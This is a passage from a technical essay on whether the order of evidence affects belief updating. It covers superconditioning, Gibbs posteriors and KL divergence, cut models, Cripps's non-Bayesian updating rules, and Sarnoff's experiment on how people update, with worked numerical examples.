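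Gallow restores commuting by always updating from the original prior. The person combines all their experiences into one list, which pairs each combination of theories with the evidence those theories jointly imply, and updates once on the whole list. The order in which items joined the list makes no difference. In the pipes example, each theory stays at one third. But the person has to remember the original prior and every experience since.

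The combined list also divides the possibilities more finely, and the probabilities of the theories never change, so the person can't learn from experience which theory is true. If Sabeen thought the trick light twice as likely to make a cube look red as not, a cube that looked red should raise her probability of a trick light from 10 to about 13 per cent. Gallow adds a correction that lets theories gain or lose probability according to how well they predicted the evidence they agree on. Here both theories agree that the cube looks red, and the correction gives the correct figure of about 13 per cent.

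### Soft evidence as conditioning in a larger space

Diaconis and Zabell showed in 1982 that someone can often reinterpret a soft update as ordinary conditioning on a proposition outside the person's own stock of propositions. This became known as *superconditioning*. Let P be the old beliefs and P′ the new ones, over a finite or countable set of possibilities w. There is a larger probability space in which P′ comes from P by conditioning if and only if some number B satisfies

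P′(w) ≤ B × P(w) for every w.

So no probability may rise by more than a fixed factor. The condition is necessary because conditioning on an event of probability z can't multiply anything by more than 1/z. To see that it is sufficient, add an event Z to the model, with

P(Z | w) = P′(w) / (B × P(w)).

The condition ensures that this is never more than 1. Summing over the possibilities gives Z a total probability of 1/B, and conditioning on Z gives each w the probability P′(w). The construction is a virtual-evidence node whose likelihoods are chosen to produce the required answer. In the rain example, raising the probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the probability of each rain possibility, so B can be 2. Z then has probability 1 given rain and 1/6 given no rain.

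With finitely many possibilities, the condition requires only that no probability rises from zero. Every Jeffrey update on a finite partition meets it, but Leitgeb and Pettigrew's additive rule can break it. Gyenis (2014) points out in *Bayes rules all* that Jeffrey updates on infinite partitions can break it too. Suppose the old probability of each whole number n from 1 upwards is (1/2)ⁿ and the new one is (1/3)(3/4)ⁿ. The probability of 20 rises by a factor of about 1,100, and the factor grows without limit for larger numbers, so conditioning on a single event could not have produced the change. Gyenis shows that conditioning can still approximate such updates.

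Gyenis applies superconditioning to the order of updates with an example about rain and RoboCop, who never gets wet unless it rains. Three possibilities are equally likely: rain with RoboCop wet, rain with RoboCop dry, and no rain. Alice sets the probability of rain to 1/2 and then the probability that RoboCop gets wet to 1/2. Bob sets the same probabilities in the opposite order. Alice ends with a probability of 1/2 for "rain and wet", and Bob with 1/3.

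Suppose Alice and Bob each lowered their probability of rain because the sky looked fairly clear, Alice from 2/3 and Bob from 3/4. Bob must then have seen a clearer sky. Gyenis builds a larger space with 14 possibilities, in which each of the four updates is conditioning on some proposition. If Alice and Bob had conditioned on the same two propositions, they would have reached the same beliefs, because conditioning commutes. They didn't, so their propositions were different. The argument works for every pair of Jeffrey updates on finite partitions that doesn't commute, and for every larger space in which both people update by conditioning.

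This makes Lange's reply precise, but only for someone who already agrees to represent each experience by the same proposition, whatever the person having it believed beforehand. A holist can represent Sabeen's look by an informative proposition if she doesn't know about the trick light and by a trivial one if she does. Superconditioning allows both representations, so it can't settle Weisberg's dilemma.

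### Planning for several possible outcomes

Because the condition on a single update is so weak, the tea-leaf reader meets it easily. Huttegger strengthens it by considering all the beliefs that a person might have after an experience. A prior P and possible posteriors P₁, …, Pₙ can come from conditioning on the cells of a partition in a larger space if and only if P is a weighted average of the posteriors:

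P(w) = B₁P₁(w) + … + BₙPₙ(w) for every w,

where the weights are not negative and sum to one. Each weight is the probability of the corresponding cell. This is a general form of the *reflection principle*, which says that present beliefs should be an average of the beliefs one might have later.

Suppose the tea-leaf reader is 10 per cent confident of a collapse. If curled leaves would raise that to 30 per cent and flat leaves to 20, no weighted average of the two equals 10, so the updates can't be conditioning on a partition. If flat leaves would instead lower it to 5 per cent, weights of 1/5 on curled and 4/5 on flat give 10, although the leaves still don't help predict the market. Huttegger therefore treats the condition as necessary for rational learning but doesn't claim it is sufficient.

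The result extends to two sets of posteriors from one prior. Both can come from conditioning within the same larger space if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors in each set. Suppose you are 40 per cent confident of rain. Reading a forecast and then looking at the sky would leave you at either 80 or 20 per cent, while the opposite order would leave you at either 60 or 30. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give 40 per cent in both cases, so both sets meet the condition. The two orders can't involve conditioning on the same partition, however, since that would produce the same possible posteriors. Order therefore still matters when the condition is met, because you would have to be learning different things in the two orders, as you would from the pundit who takes offence at being interviewed second.

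## Does order still not matter when a loss function replaces the likelihood?

A statistician often has no trustworthy model to supply a likelihood. Suppose a firm wants to know its employees' median commute, the time that half of them exceed. An ordinary Bayesian would have to model the whole distribution of commuting times, including the longest ones, and then work out the median from it. If the model is wrong, the estimated median may be wrong too. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, propose updating beliefs about the median directly, using a *loss function* that gives each candidate value θ a penalty l(θ, x) for each observation x.

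Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, add that people are more likely to have real prior information about such quantities. For example, doctors know something about how well existing treatments work, but probably have no opinion about the shape parameter of a gamma distribution.

For a median the usual loss is the distance |θ − x|, because the median is the value with the smallest average distance from the data. The update is

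π(θ | x) = exp(−w l(θ, x)) π(θ) / Z,

where Z is the normalising constant. This is the *Gibbs posterior*, and the method also goes by the name of generalised Bayes. The positive number w, the *learning rate*, sets how heavily losses count against the prior. If the loss is −log p(x | θ) and w is 1, the exponential is the likelihood and the rule is Bayes' theorem.

### Why the Gibbs posterior ignores order

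Suppose the firm considers medians of 20, 30 and 40 minutes equally likely and sets w at 0.1. One employee reports a commute of 28 minutes and another reports 90.

| Median | Start | After 28 | Then 90 | After 90 | Then 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.092 |
| 30 minutes | 0.333 | 0.522 | 0.454 | 0.245 | 0.454 |
| 40 minutes | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.454 | 0.665 | 0.454 |

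Order makes no difference to the final beliefs because the two exponentials multiply to exp(−w[l(θ, x₁) + l(θ, x₂)]), and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The total losses here are 78, 62 and 62. Updating once on the total gives the same result, so the rule is also sequentially coherent. The Bayes factor for θ against θ′ is exp(−w[l(θ, x) − l(θ′, x)]). It depends on the observation and not on current beliefs, so it is Field's multiplier with its value set by a loss function.

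(The loss also limits the influence of extreme values. A report of 900 minutes would have had the same effect as 90, because it adds the same 810 to the loss of every candidate.)

A loss can also express information that has no probability model, such as an expert's remark that θ is close to 0, for which Bissiri and colleagues suggest the loss wθ². According to *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information*, updating on such a remark and conditioning on an event give the same result in either order, because both steps multiply the weight of each possibility, by 0 or 1 for conditioning and by an exponential for the remark.

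### From coherence to KL divergence

Bissiri and colleagues also argue in the opposite direction, from sequential coherence to the Gibbs posterior. They treat reporting a posterior as a decision. Someone with prior π sees x and chooses the distribution ν that minimises

(expected loss under ν) + D(ν, π),

where D measures how far ν lies from the prior. The expected loss favours values that fit the data, and D penalises moving away from the prior. The two terms are added because the data are supposed to be a separate source of information from whatever produced the prior.

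The result depends on these assumptions:

- The distance has the form D(ν, π) = Σ π(θ) g(ν(θ)/π(θ)), where g is a differentiable convex function with g(1) = 0. Statisticians call such distances *g-divergences* or *f-divergences*.
- The quantity to be minimised has a single minimum.
- Choosing ν after one loss, and then choosing again after another with the first answer as the prior, gives the same result as choosing once after the sum of the losses. This must hold for every prior, every pair of losses and every set of hypotheses.

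Under these assumptions D must be KL divergence, up to a positive multiplier.

Two hypotheses, A and B, are enough to show why. Let the probability of A be p₀ at the start, p₁ after one loss and p₂ after both. At the minimum the slope of the combined quantity is zero, so for the first step

l(B) − l(A) = g′(p₁/p₀) − g′((1−p₁)/(1−p₀)).

The same equation holds for the step from p₁ to p₂, and for the single step from p₀ to p₂ with the total loss. Loss differences add, so the right-hand sides must add too. Now suppose that all three probabilities are tiny, with p₁/p₀ = s and p₂/p₁ = t. The ratios for B are then all close to 1, and in the limit the condition becomes

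g′(s) + g′(t) = g′(st) + g′(1).

The function g′ minus a constant turns multiplication into addition, so g′ must be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. Integrating gives g(t) = k t log t plus a multiple of t − 1. The last term cancels when summed over all the hypotheses, so the divergence is k times KL divergence.

With KL divergence as the distance, the combined quantity equals KL(ν, Gibbs posterior) − log Z, so it is smallest when ν is the Gibbs posterior. The multiplier k becomes a learning rate of 1/k.

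*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) describes KL divergence as the only measure of closeness to the prior that makes the order of the data irrelevant. That is true within the family of distances the proof considers. Outside that family, the squared distance behind Leitgeb and Pettigrew's additive rule also makes order irrelevant, until a probability reaches zero. With two hypotheses, A and B, using half the sum of squared differences between new and old probabilities lowers the probability of A by half the amount by which A's loss exceeds B's, whatever that probability is. Successive changes therefore add up to the same total in any order.

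Bissiri and colleagues have another derivation that doesn't mention distance at all. It assumes five things about the updating rule:

- The rule is sequentially coherent.
- Ruling out some hypotheses before the update gives the same result as ruling them out afterwards.
- Raising the loss of some hypotheses, and leaving the rest alone, lowers the total probability of the ones whose loss rose.
- A loss that is equal for all hypotheses changes nothing.
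- Adding a constant to the loss changes nothing.

They prove that, with three hypotheses, only the exponential form satisfies all five assumptions. Since a sensible rule shouldn't change with the number of hypotheses, they conclude that this form is the only candidate in general. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) examines what each assumption in a similar list contributes. Without the assumption about larger losses, the learning rate could be negative, which would move beliefs towards the hypotheses that fit worst. If sequential coherence is dropped, the update may depend on the order of the evidence.

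### A squared penalty

To see a failure, replace KL divergence with half the sum of (new − old)² / old. This is the g-divergence with g(t) = ½(t − 1)². For two hypotheses, if the loss of A exceeds that of B by a, the new probability of A is

p − a × p(1 − p),

or zero if that is negative. Suppose A and B start at 0.5 each. One observation gives them losses of 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0.8 and 0. The table shows the probability of A, with a learning rate of 1 for the Gibbs posterior.

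| | 0.4 first | Then 0.8 | 0.8 first | Then 0.4 | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty | 0.400 | 0.208 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.200 |
| Gibbs posterior | 0.401 | 0.231 | 0.310 | 0.231 | 0.231 |

The squared penalty gives three different answers to the same question. Each loss moves the probability by an amount proportional to p(1 − p), which falls as p moves away from a half, so the effect of a loss depends on what came before it. The updates are nearly right when the steps are small. Dividing the total loss of 1.2 into a hundred equal pieces and updating on each with the squared penalty also gives 0.231.

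Order matters much more when losses are large. Suppose one observation gives A a loss of 2 and the alternative a loss of 0, and another gives the reverse. The losses cancel exactly, so the Gibbs posterior returns to 0.5 in either order. Under the squared penalty, the first observation takes A's probability to zero, where it stays because moving away from an old probability of zero would incur an infinite penalty. In the opposite order, A's probability goes to 1 and stays there. Updating on both observations at once leaves it at 0.5.

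Some statisticians accept this kind of behaviour. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) deliberately allows distances other than KL divergence, which can produce posteriors that aren't coherent. It traces the demand for coherence to two assumptions, that the prior expresses one's beliefs properly and that computing power is unlimited. People who doubt their prior, or who only have the computing power to search a limited set of distributions, don't meet one of these assumptions. They can still get a result that doesn't depend on order by updating the original prior with the total loss each time, but then they have to store every loss.

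Coherence also makes it easy to remove evidence. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) examines how to remove a loss already used in an update, for instance because a person has withdrawn their data. Because losses add in the Gibbs posterior, multiplying by exp(+w l) and normalising removes the loss. If the employee with the 90-minute commute withdraws their data, the firm returns to 0.286, 0.522 and 0.192, whichever report came first. Under the squared penalty, undoing a step requires knowing where in the sequence it occurred, and if a probability has reached zero, its earlier value cannot be recovered.

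### Losses that depend on other data or on current beliefs

All of this assumes that the loss on a whole data set is the sum of the losses on its parts, which isn't true of every useful loss. Bissiri and colleagues look for genetic variants that affect survival in 918 colon cancer patients. Their loss uses only the order in which the patients died. For each death, it compares that patient's predicted risk with the total risk of everyone still under observation at the time.

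If a hospital applied this loss to one patient at a time, it would compare each patient only with themselves. The loss would be zero for every possible genetic effect, and beliefs would never move from the prior. The hospital can still update in steps if it uses the change in the total loss as the loss for each new patient. The loss for later data then takes account of the earlier data, as Loredo argued likelihoods must.

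In other cases the loss depends on the current beliefs. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a sample is type A or type B. It has a reliable test and a cheap kit that it understands poorly. If the sample is type A, the kit's chance of showing positive is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the laboratory thinks these equally likely. If it is type B, the chance is 0.5. The laboratory wants to learn how the kit behaves, but it doesn't trust this description of the kit enough to let the kit's results affect its beliefs about the type. A *cut model* allows this by blocking the flow of information in that direction.

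Nicholls, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference*, show that a cut model is a Gibbs posterior with an unusual loss. Write φ for the type, θ for the kit's chance of a positive and Y for the kit's results. The loss from the kit is

−log p(Y | φ, θ) + log p(Y | φ).

The second term cancels any information about φ that the laboratory would have gained from the kit. But p(Y | φ) is an average over the current beliefs about θ, so the loss depends on the prior.

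Suppose the reliable test has left the types at even odds, and the kit then shows two positives. Two positives have probability ½(0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.34 under type A and 0.25 under type B. The correction divides each probability by itself, so the odds stay even, as the laboratory intended. Now suppose the laboratory updates on one result at a time but always calculates the second term from its original beliefs about the kit. Each positive then has probability 0.5 under either type, so the correction for two positives is 0.25. The odds become 0.34/0.25 to 0.25/0.25, or 1.36 to 1, so the kit has influenced beliefs about the type.

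Calculating the second correction from the updated beliefs fixes this. After one positive, the chance that a type A sample gives another is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The corrections multiply to 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, and the odds stay even. Nicholls and colleagues call a loss *prequentially additive* if the loss on all the data equals the sum of the losses on the parts, with each part's loss calculated from the beliefs held just before that part arrived. The equality must hold for every way of dividing the data and every order of the parts.

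This condition is weaker than ordinary additivity, but if a loss is prequentially additive with respect to its own Gibbs posterior, that posterior is still coherent and the argument for KL divergence still holds. Nicholls and colleagues concede that this has "a circular feeling", because the condition refers to the same update that it is supposed to justify. In practice, one proposes a loss and then checks that the condition holds. It holds for cut models and for *semi-modular inference*, which lets limited information through the cut. An influence parameter sets how much, from 0 (a complete cut) to 1 (ordinary Bayesian inference).

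### Re-tuning between steps

*Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) proves coherence for a fixed value of the influence parameter. In practice people choose the value that gives the best predictions, and that value may change as data arrive. The learning rate w raises the same difficulty. In ordinary Bayesian inference the likelihood fixes the scale of the loss. An analyst who only wants to estimate the minimiser of a loss l has no such scale, because l and 10 × l have the same minimiser, and must set w some other way.

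For squared-error loss with a normal prior, one method from Bissiri and colleagues sets w to 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the data. Suppose two equally large batches have the same average but variances of 1 and 4, so the pooled variance is 2.5. The table shows the weights on each batch's losses under four ways of applying the method.

| How the analyst sets w | Batch 1 first | Batch 2 first | Both at once |
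|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in advance, at 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| From each batch's own variance | 0.5 and 0.125 | 0.5 and 0.125 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| From all data so far, for the newest batch only | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.125 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| From all data so far, starting again from the prior | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 |

Like the free-energy update, using each batch's own variance commutes but isn't sequentially coherent. Using a running variance for the newest batch neither commutes nor is sequentially coherent. The last method gives the same final answer in every case, but the analyst has to keep the data.

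Bissiri and colleagues also consider treating w as a second unknown with its own prior. Joint updates of θ and w then commute, because the losses w × l(θ, x) still add. But if the losses are never negative, every observation favours a smaller w, so the data may end up with little weight. Martin and Syring reject this approach because they think the data carry no direct information about the learning rate. They instead tune it by resampling, so that 95 per cent intervals contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. They also don't regard coherence by itself as a compelling reason to use a Gibbs posterior. For someone who shares that view, it is reasonable to give up some coherence for reliable intervals.

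### When is the result a belief?

Bissiri and colleagues call the Gibbs posterior a valid representation of subjective uncertainty. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, disagree in most cases. They prove that a Gibbs posterior matches an ordinary Bayesian posterior, with the same prior and for every possible observation, if and only if

l(θ, x) = −(1/w) log p(x | θ) + c(x)

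for some likelihood p and some term c(x) that doesn't involve θ. In other words, the loss has to be a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. The term c(x) is harmless because it cancels when one normalises.

A loss corresponds to a likelihood if exp(−w l(θ, x)), perhaps multiplied by some function of x alone, sums or integrates to one over x for every θ. The loss for the median meets this condition when observations can be any real number, because exp(−w|θ − x|) then has the same integral for every θ and can be scaled into a probability density, the Laplace distribution. So although the firm set out to avoid a model, its posterior is the same as if it had assumed that commuting times follow a Laplace distribution around the median, with a spread fixed by w.

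McAlinn and Takanashi give an example of a loss-based update that no likelihood could produce. Suppose the unknown is the spread σ of some measurements, and the loss for a measurement y is y²/(2σ²), which is the loss from a normal model centred on zero without its log σ term. For any nonzero y, a larger σ has a smaller loss, so every such observation makes larger values of σ more probable. No likelihood can have that effect, because a Bayesian's prior must be an average of their possible posteriors, and here every posterior would favour larger σ than the prior does. The update still commutes and is sequentially coherent, because the losses add, so order-invariance isn't enough to make an update Bayesian.

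When the test fails, McAlinn and Takanashi call the result a *decision posterior*. It is a randomised rule for choosing an action θ after seeing the data, and π is a default rule that needn't express any beliefs. Spreading the choice over several actions requires an unusual attitude to risk, because someone who ranks randomised rules by their expected utility always does at least as well by picking the single best action. A spread-out posterior therefore makes sense only if departing from the default is itself penalised.

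The argument that this cost is KL divergence relies on a condition about unrelated problems. If the defaults for two problems are independent and their losses add, the chosen rules should be independent too. Under the squared penalty they aren't. Take two separate choices between A and B, each with a default of 0.5 and losses of 0.4 for A and 0 for B. Solved separately, each gives A a probability of 0.4, so A should come up in both with probability 0.16, but minimising the combined penalty gives 0.15. Among f-divergences, only KL divergence avoids this dependence. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) also uses an independence condition to single out KL divergence, for people who move to the nearest beliefs that fit what they have learned, as in the KL approach to target probabilities.

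For a decision posterior, the normalising constant Z is no longer the probability of the data. Adding c(x) to the loss leaves the posterior unchanged but multiplies Z by exp(−w c(x)). Two analysts with identical posteriors could therefore report very different "Bayes factors" between models if they use different conventions for the constant in each model's loss.

Exchangeability doesn't carry over either, because a loss that isn't a log-likelihood need not come with any joint probabilities for the data. An additive loss ignores order because the analyst defined it as a sum, whether or not order is informative. If commutes have lengthened steadily all year, the firm's total loss is the same as if the same reports had arrived in random order, and its posterior for the median doesn't reflect the trend.

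## Which systematic departures from Bayes' rule still ignore order?

An additive loss gives the same answer whatever the order of the evidence, even without a probability model. People can also misuse a sound model by giving new evidence too much or too little weight, or by forgetting how rare a disease is when they interpret a test result. Only some of these errors make the order of the evidence matter.

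### Evidence that adds up on another scale

Cripps considers observations with a finite number of possible results, each with a known probability under every hypothesis. An updating rule takes the current belief and the result and returns a new belief. Cripps places four axioms on it:

- *Uninformativeness*: if each result is equally probable under all the hypotheses, beliefs don't change.
- *Symmetry*: the names of the results don't matter, only their probabilities.
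- *Divisibility*: learning the result in one step leads to the same belief as learning first whether it was result 1 and then, if it wasn't, which of the others it was.
- *Non-dogmatism*: there is a starting belief from which the person can reach every other belief, and only one set of likelihood ratios leads to each.

A rule satisfies all four if and only if it converts the current belief into a "shadow" belief by a fixed one-to-one function F, applies Bayes' rule to the shadow belief with the correct likelihoods, and converts the result back. If F leaves every belief unchanged, the rule is Bayes' rule.

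The case of two hypotheses shows why. The axioms imply that only the likelihood ratio matters. Suppose someone tosses a coin before running a test. "Heads, then positive" is half as probable as "positive" under each hypothesis, but the toss is uninformative, so both results must have the same effect. Let x be the person's log-odds and z the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. By divisibility, evidence of strength z followed by evidence of strength y has the same effect as a single piece of evidence of strength z + y.

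Take the starting belief from the last axiom, and let g(x) be the strength of evidence that would move someone from there to x. A person at x is in the same position as someone who began at the starting belief and has since received g(x). Further evidence of strength z brings the total to g(x) + z, so

g(new log-odds) = g(old log-odds) + z.

The shadow belief has log-odds g(x). Evidence adds up on this scale as it does on the ordinary log-odds scale for a Bayesian, so its order makes no difference.

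Some of these rules are quite unlike Bayes' rule. In one of Cripps's examples, evidence of strength z adds z/b to the quantity 1/(1 − p) − 1/p, where p is the probability of the hypothesis and b is a constant. With b = 1, a likelihood ratio of 4 takes a person from 50 to 66 per cent, nearly doubling the odds. It takes someone at 90 per cent only to 91, multiplying the odds by about 1.15, whereas Bayes' rule would take them to 97. So the Bayes factor can depend on the current belief even though order never matters. This is consistent with Wagner's theorem, which is about updates on two different partitions, because here every update is on the same hypotheses.

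Another such rule, which Cripps calls "bad Bayesian updating", swaps the two hypotheses' likelihoods. Someone who follows it becomes surer of a hypothesis with every piece of evidence against it, but ends up with the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in.

### Powers of the likelihood ratio and powers of the prior

The simplest departure from Bayes' rule in Cripps's class takes g to be a multiple of x. On the odds scale this gives

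new odds = (likelihood ratio)^k × old odds.

If k is below 1, the person underreacts to evidence, and if k is above 1, they overreact. In the bus example, each period without a bus has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 for good service against bad. If someone with k = 1/2 starts at even odds and updates every period, their odds of good service fall from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4, which is a probability of 20 per cent. A latecomer with the same k and starting odds who learns that two periods have passed without a bus multiplies those odds by the square root of 1/16 and also reaches 1/4.

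Moving halfway to the Bayesian posterior, as before, gives 28 per cent with one update and 23 with two. Four updates, one for each half-period, give about 21.5, and the figure approaches 20 as the intervals get shorter. Cripps shows that this holds in general for evidence of this kind. Halfway averaging applied continuously becomes the power rule with k = 1/2.

Other people go wrong on the prior. Psychologists call it *base-rate neglect* when someone gives too little weight to how common a condition was before the evidence came in. The economist David Grether proposed a model in 1980 that allows for both kinds of error. As Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, writes it, in odds rather than logarithms,

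new odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (old odds)^δ.

With δ = 1 this is the power rule, and order doesn't matter. When δ is below 1, the person neglects the base rate, and order matters because each update shrinks the effect of everything before it. Suppose β is 1, δ is 0.5 and the prior odds are even. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, followed by evidence with a ratio of 1/4, takes the odds to 4 and then to √4 × 1/4 = 0.5. In the opposite order, the odds go to 1/4 and then to √(1/4) × 4 = 2.

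After n pieces of evidence, the latest piece has weight β in the log-odds, the one before it βδ, the one before that βδ², and so on. If δ is above 1, the earliest evidence counts most. Base-rate neglect also limits how sure a person can become. With δ = 0.5, repeated evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves the odds from 1 to 4, 8 and 11.3, but never past 16, a probability of 94 per cent. Cripps, however, proves that a continuous rule satisfying the four axioms leads to the truth given enough independent data, provided that it respects conclusive evidence and the data can distinguish the hypotheses.

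The table shows the final odds under several rules when the two pieces of evidence have likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4. These ratios cancel, so under Bayes' rule the two pieces together leave the odds unchanged. The "extra doubling" rule multiplies the odds by twice the likelihood ratio at every update.

| | 4 first, then 1/4 | 1/4 first, then 4 | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
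| Likelihood ratio to the power 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Old odds to the power 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Halfway averaging | 0.94 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Extra doubling | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Halfway averaging obeys the uninformativeness axiom, because a single worthless signal leaves the belief unchanged. But two signals that are worthless as a pair can still change the belief if they arrive separately. Cripps uses this kind of case to argue for divisibility. Without it, someone who wants to ignore worthless evidence can't be sure of doing so, and the error may grow without limit over a long enough run of signals.

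### Ignoring order without being divisible

The extra doubling rule commutes because it only multiplies, but it isn't sequentially coherent. Someone who waits at the bus stop and updates twice ends at odds of 2 × 1/4 × 2 × 1/4 = 1/4. The latecomer, who updates once on the combined evidence, ends at 2 × 1/16 = 1/8. Sequential coherence also failed when analysts set a learning rate separately for each batch of data.

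The rule breaks the uninformativeness axiom because it doubles the odds even when the news is uninformative. Any rule that obeys this axiom and always ignores order must also be divisible. Suppose someone learns that no bus came in either of two periods, and then that none came in the first. The second report adds nothing, so it shouldn't change their belief. In the opposite order, the two reports amount to updating on one period at a time. If order never matters, both orders must lead to the same belief, so one update on both periods must give the same result as two separate updates.

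A rule can avoid this by ignoring order only for independent observations. For example, someone might treat every likelihood below 0.1 as 0.1. Each period without a bus still has likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.8, so updating after each of two periods gives odds of 1/16, a probability of 6 per cent. Updating on both periods at once, the person treats the likelihood of 0.04 as 0.1, leaves the other at 0.64, and ends at 14 per cent. Independent reports would commute under this rule, because each has a fixed multiplier, but the two overlapping reports above would not. Cripps proves that among rules that pass each likelihood through a fixed increasing function, only the power rule satisfies the four axioms.

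### What singles out Bayes' rule

A Bayesian's expected future belief equals their present belief. The power rule lacks this property. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 10 per cent, and a test is positive 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 10 per cent if it is false. The test then has an 18 per cent chance of being positive. A Bayesian moves to 50 per cent after a positive and 1.2 per cent after a negative, and the average, weighted by the chance of each result, is 10 per cent. With k = 1/2 the two beliefs are 25 and 3.6 per cent, and the weighted average is 7.4. With k = 2 they are 90 and 0.1 per cent, and the weighted average is 16.3. Before seeing the result, a person using the power rule can therefore expect their belief to fall on average if k = 1/2 and to rise if k = 2.

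In the 2018 version of the paper, Cripps proves that a divisible rule without this drift must be Bayes' rule. Suppose there are two hypotheses. Let p be the present belief in H, let a result have likelihood a if H is true and b if it is false, and let u be the new belief. The product of u and the result's probability, pa + (1 − p)b, must sum to p over all the results, however finely they are divided. The product for a result must therefore equal the sum of the products for its parts, so it has the linear form ca + db, with c + d = p. As evidence against H grows stronger, u approaches d/(1 − p). If the person can become almost certain that H is false, d must be 0, which leaves u = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

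Many rules that aren't divisible avoid the drift. Cripps shows that each is equivalent to Bayes' rule with the wrong likelihoods. At even odds, the person who moves halfway acts like a Bayesian who thinks that the chance of no bus is 0.35 if the service is good and 0.65 if it is bad, instead of 0.2 and 0.8. After one period without a bus, the implied chances are 0.395 and 0.695. The multiplier changes with the belief, and no shadow scale makes the updates Bayesian, so they aren't divisible.

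With three or more hypotheses, a much weaker condition is enough if the rule is also continuous and respects conclusive evidence. The present belief only has to be a weighted average of the possible new beliefs, with any weights. Suppose hypotheses A, B and C are equally likely and assign probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 to a positive result. A Bayesian's probability for A stays at a third whatever the result. Someone with k = 2 squares the likelihoods, so their probability for A falls to 27 per cent after either result. This violates the condition, because any weighted average of 27 and 27 per cent is 27 per cent, not a third.

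*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2024) derives Bayes' rule from the value of information instead. In David Blackwell's ordering, one observation is more informative than another if every Bayesian would do at least as well with it in any decision. Whitmeyer calls an updating rule *Blackwell monotone* if people who use it would also do at least as well with a more informative observation in any decision, and *strictly* so if every real gain in information also helps them in at least one decision. Doing well here means having a high true expected payoff, counting losses from mistakes.

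Underreaction can make extra information harmful. Suppose a hypothesis is 50 per cent likely, and an action earns 20 if it is true and loses 30 if it is false. Acting then has a positive expected return only if the hypothesis is more than 60 per cent likely. After a detailed report, a Bayesian's probability for the hypothesis would be 0, 62.5 or 87.5 per cent, each with probability 1/3. A cruder report merges the two higher results into one, after which the Bayesian's probability would be 75 per cent.

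Whitmeyer uses this decision for someone who moves halfway to the Bayesian posterior, but a person who follows the power rule with k = 1/2 also earns less with the detailed report than with the crude one. After the crude report, their belief is 0 or 63 per cent. They act at 63 per cent and earn 5 on average. After the detailed report, their belief is 0, 56 or 73 per cent. They act only at 73 per cent, missing a profitable chance at 56 per cent, and earn about 4.6 on average. Whitmeyer notes that information can have negative value under both Cripps's rules and Grether's model.

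Whitmeyer's main theorem covers rules that distort the Bayesian posterior in the same way whatever the observation. Among these, only Bayes' rule is strictly Blackwell monotone. If monotonicity need not be strict and the distortion is continuous, the only additional rule for three or more hypotheses is to keep one fixed belief whatever the evidence. For two hypotheses, a rule can also limit extreme beliefs, for example by treating anything below 10 per cent as 10 and anything above 90 as 90.

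That last rule shows how far valuing information is from ignoring order. Apply it after each of two pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 81 and 1/81, starting from 50 per cent. If the favourable evidence comes first, the person stops at 90 per cent and then falls to 10. In the opposite order they end at 90. The power rule has the opposite combination, since it ignores order but can make information harmful. (Whitmeyer also constructs a strictly monotone rule other than Bayes' rule, but its distortion depends on how informative the whole observation was.)

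### Do people's updates ignore order?

Sarnoff tested this with 240 people recruited online. A computer picked one of two decks of cards, A or B, and the participant saw four cards drawn from it with replacement, reporting the probability that it was deck A after each card. In one version, the chance of drawing a blue card was 0.6 from deck A and 0.4 from deck B, and in another it was 0.8 and 0.2. Participants were paid for accuracy. In many sequences one card conflicted with the rest, and its position varied so that Sarnoff could compare each person's answers to the same cards in different orders.

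Sarnoff's main tests of order use the participants who started from even odds, excluding those who made elementary mistakes in at least half of their answers. In the 0.6 version, reports were 9 percentage points lower after three cards, and about 10 points lower after four, if the conflicting card came last rather than earlier. Its exact position among the earlier cards changed reports by at most about 1 point. In the 0.8 version, reports were 14 to 15 points lower if the conflicting card came last.

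A minority of participants caused these averages. A statistical model that sorted participants by their answers put 14 of 47 in the order-dependent group in the 0.6 version and 11 of 48 in the 0.8 version. In the 0.6 version, this group's reports after four cards were 38 points lower when the conflicting card came last. They often favoured the deck that the overall evidence counted against, then recovered as soon as another card agreed with the earlier ones. The remaining 70 to 77 per cent of participants showed almost no effect of order.

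Grether's model doesn't fit the minority well, although it predicts that recent evidence will count for more. On the log-odds scale, moving the conflicting card from second to third should change the answer by δ times as much as moving it from third to last. The first change was close to zero, so δ would have to be close to zero too, meaning that these people attend only to the latest card. But such people would give the same answer after three cards as after four. Whenever the conflicting card wasn't last, the minority stayed within a few points of the right answers, which were 60 per cent after three cards and 69 per cent after four.

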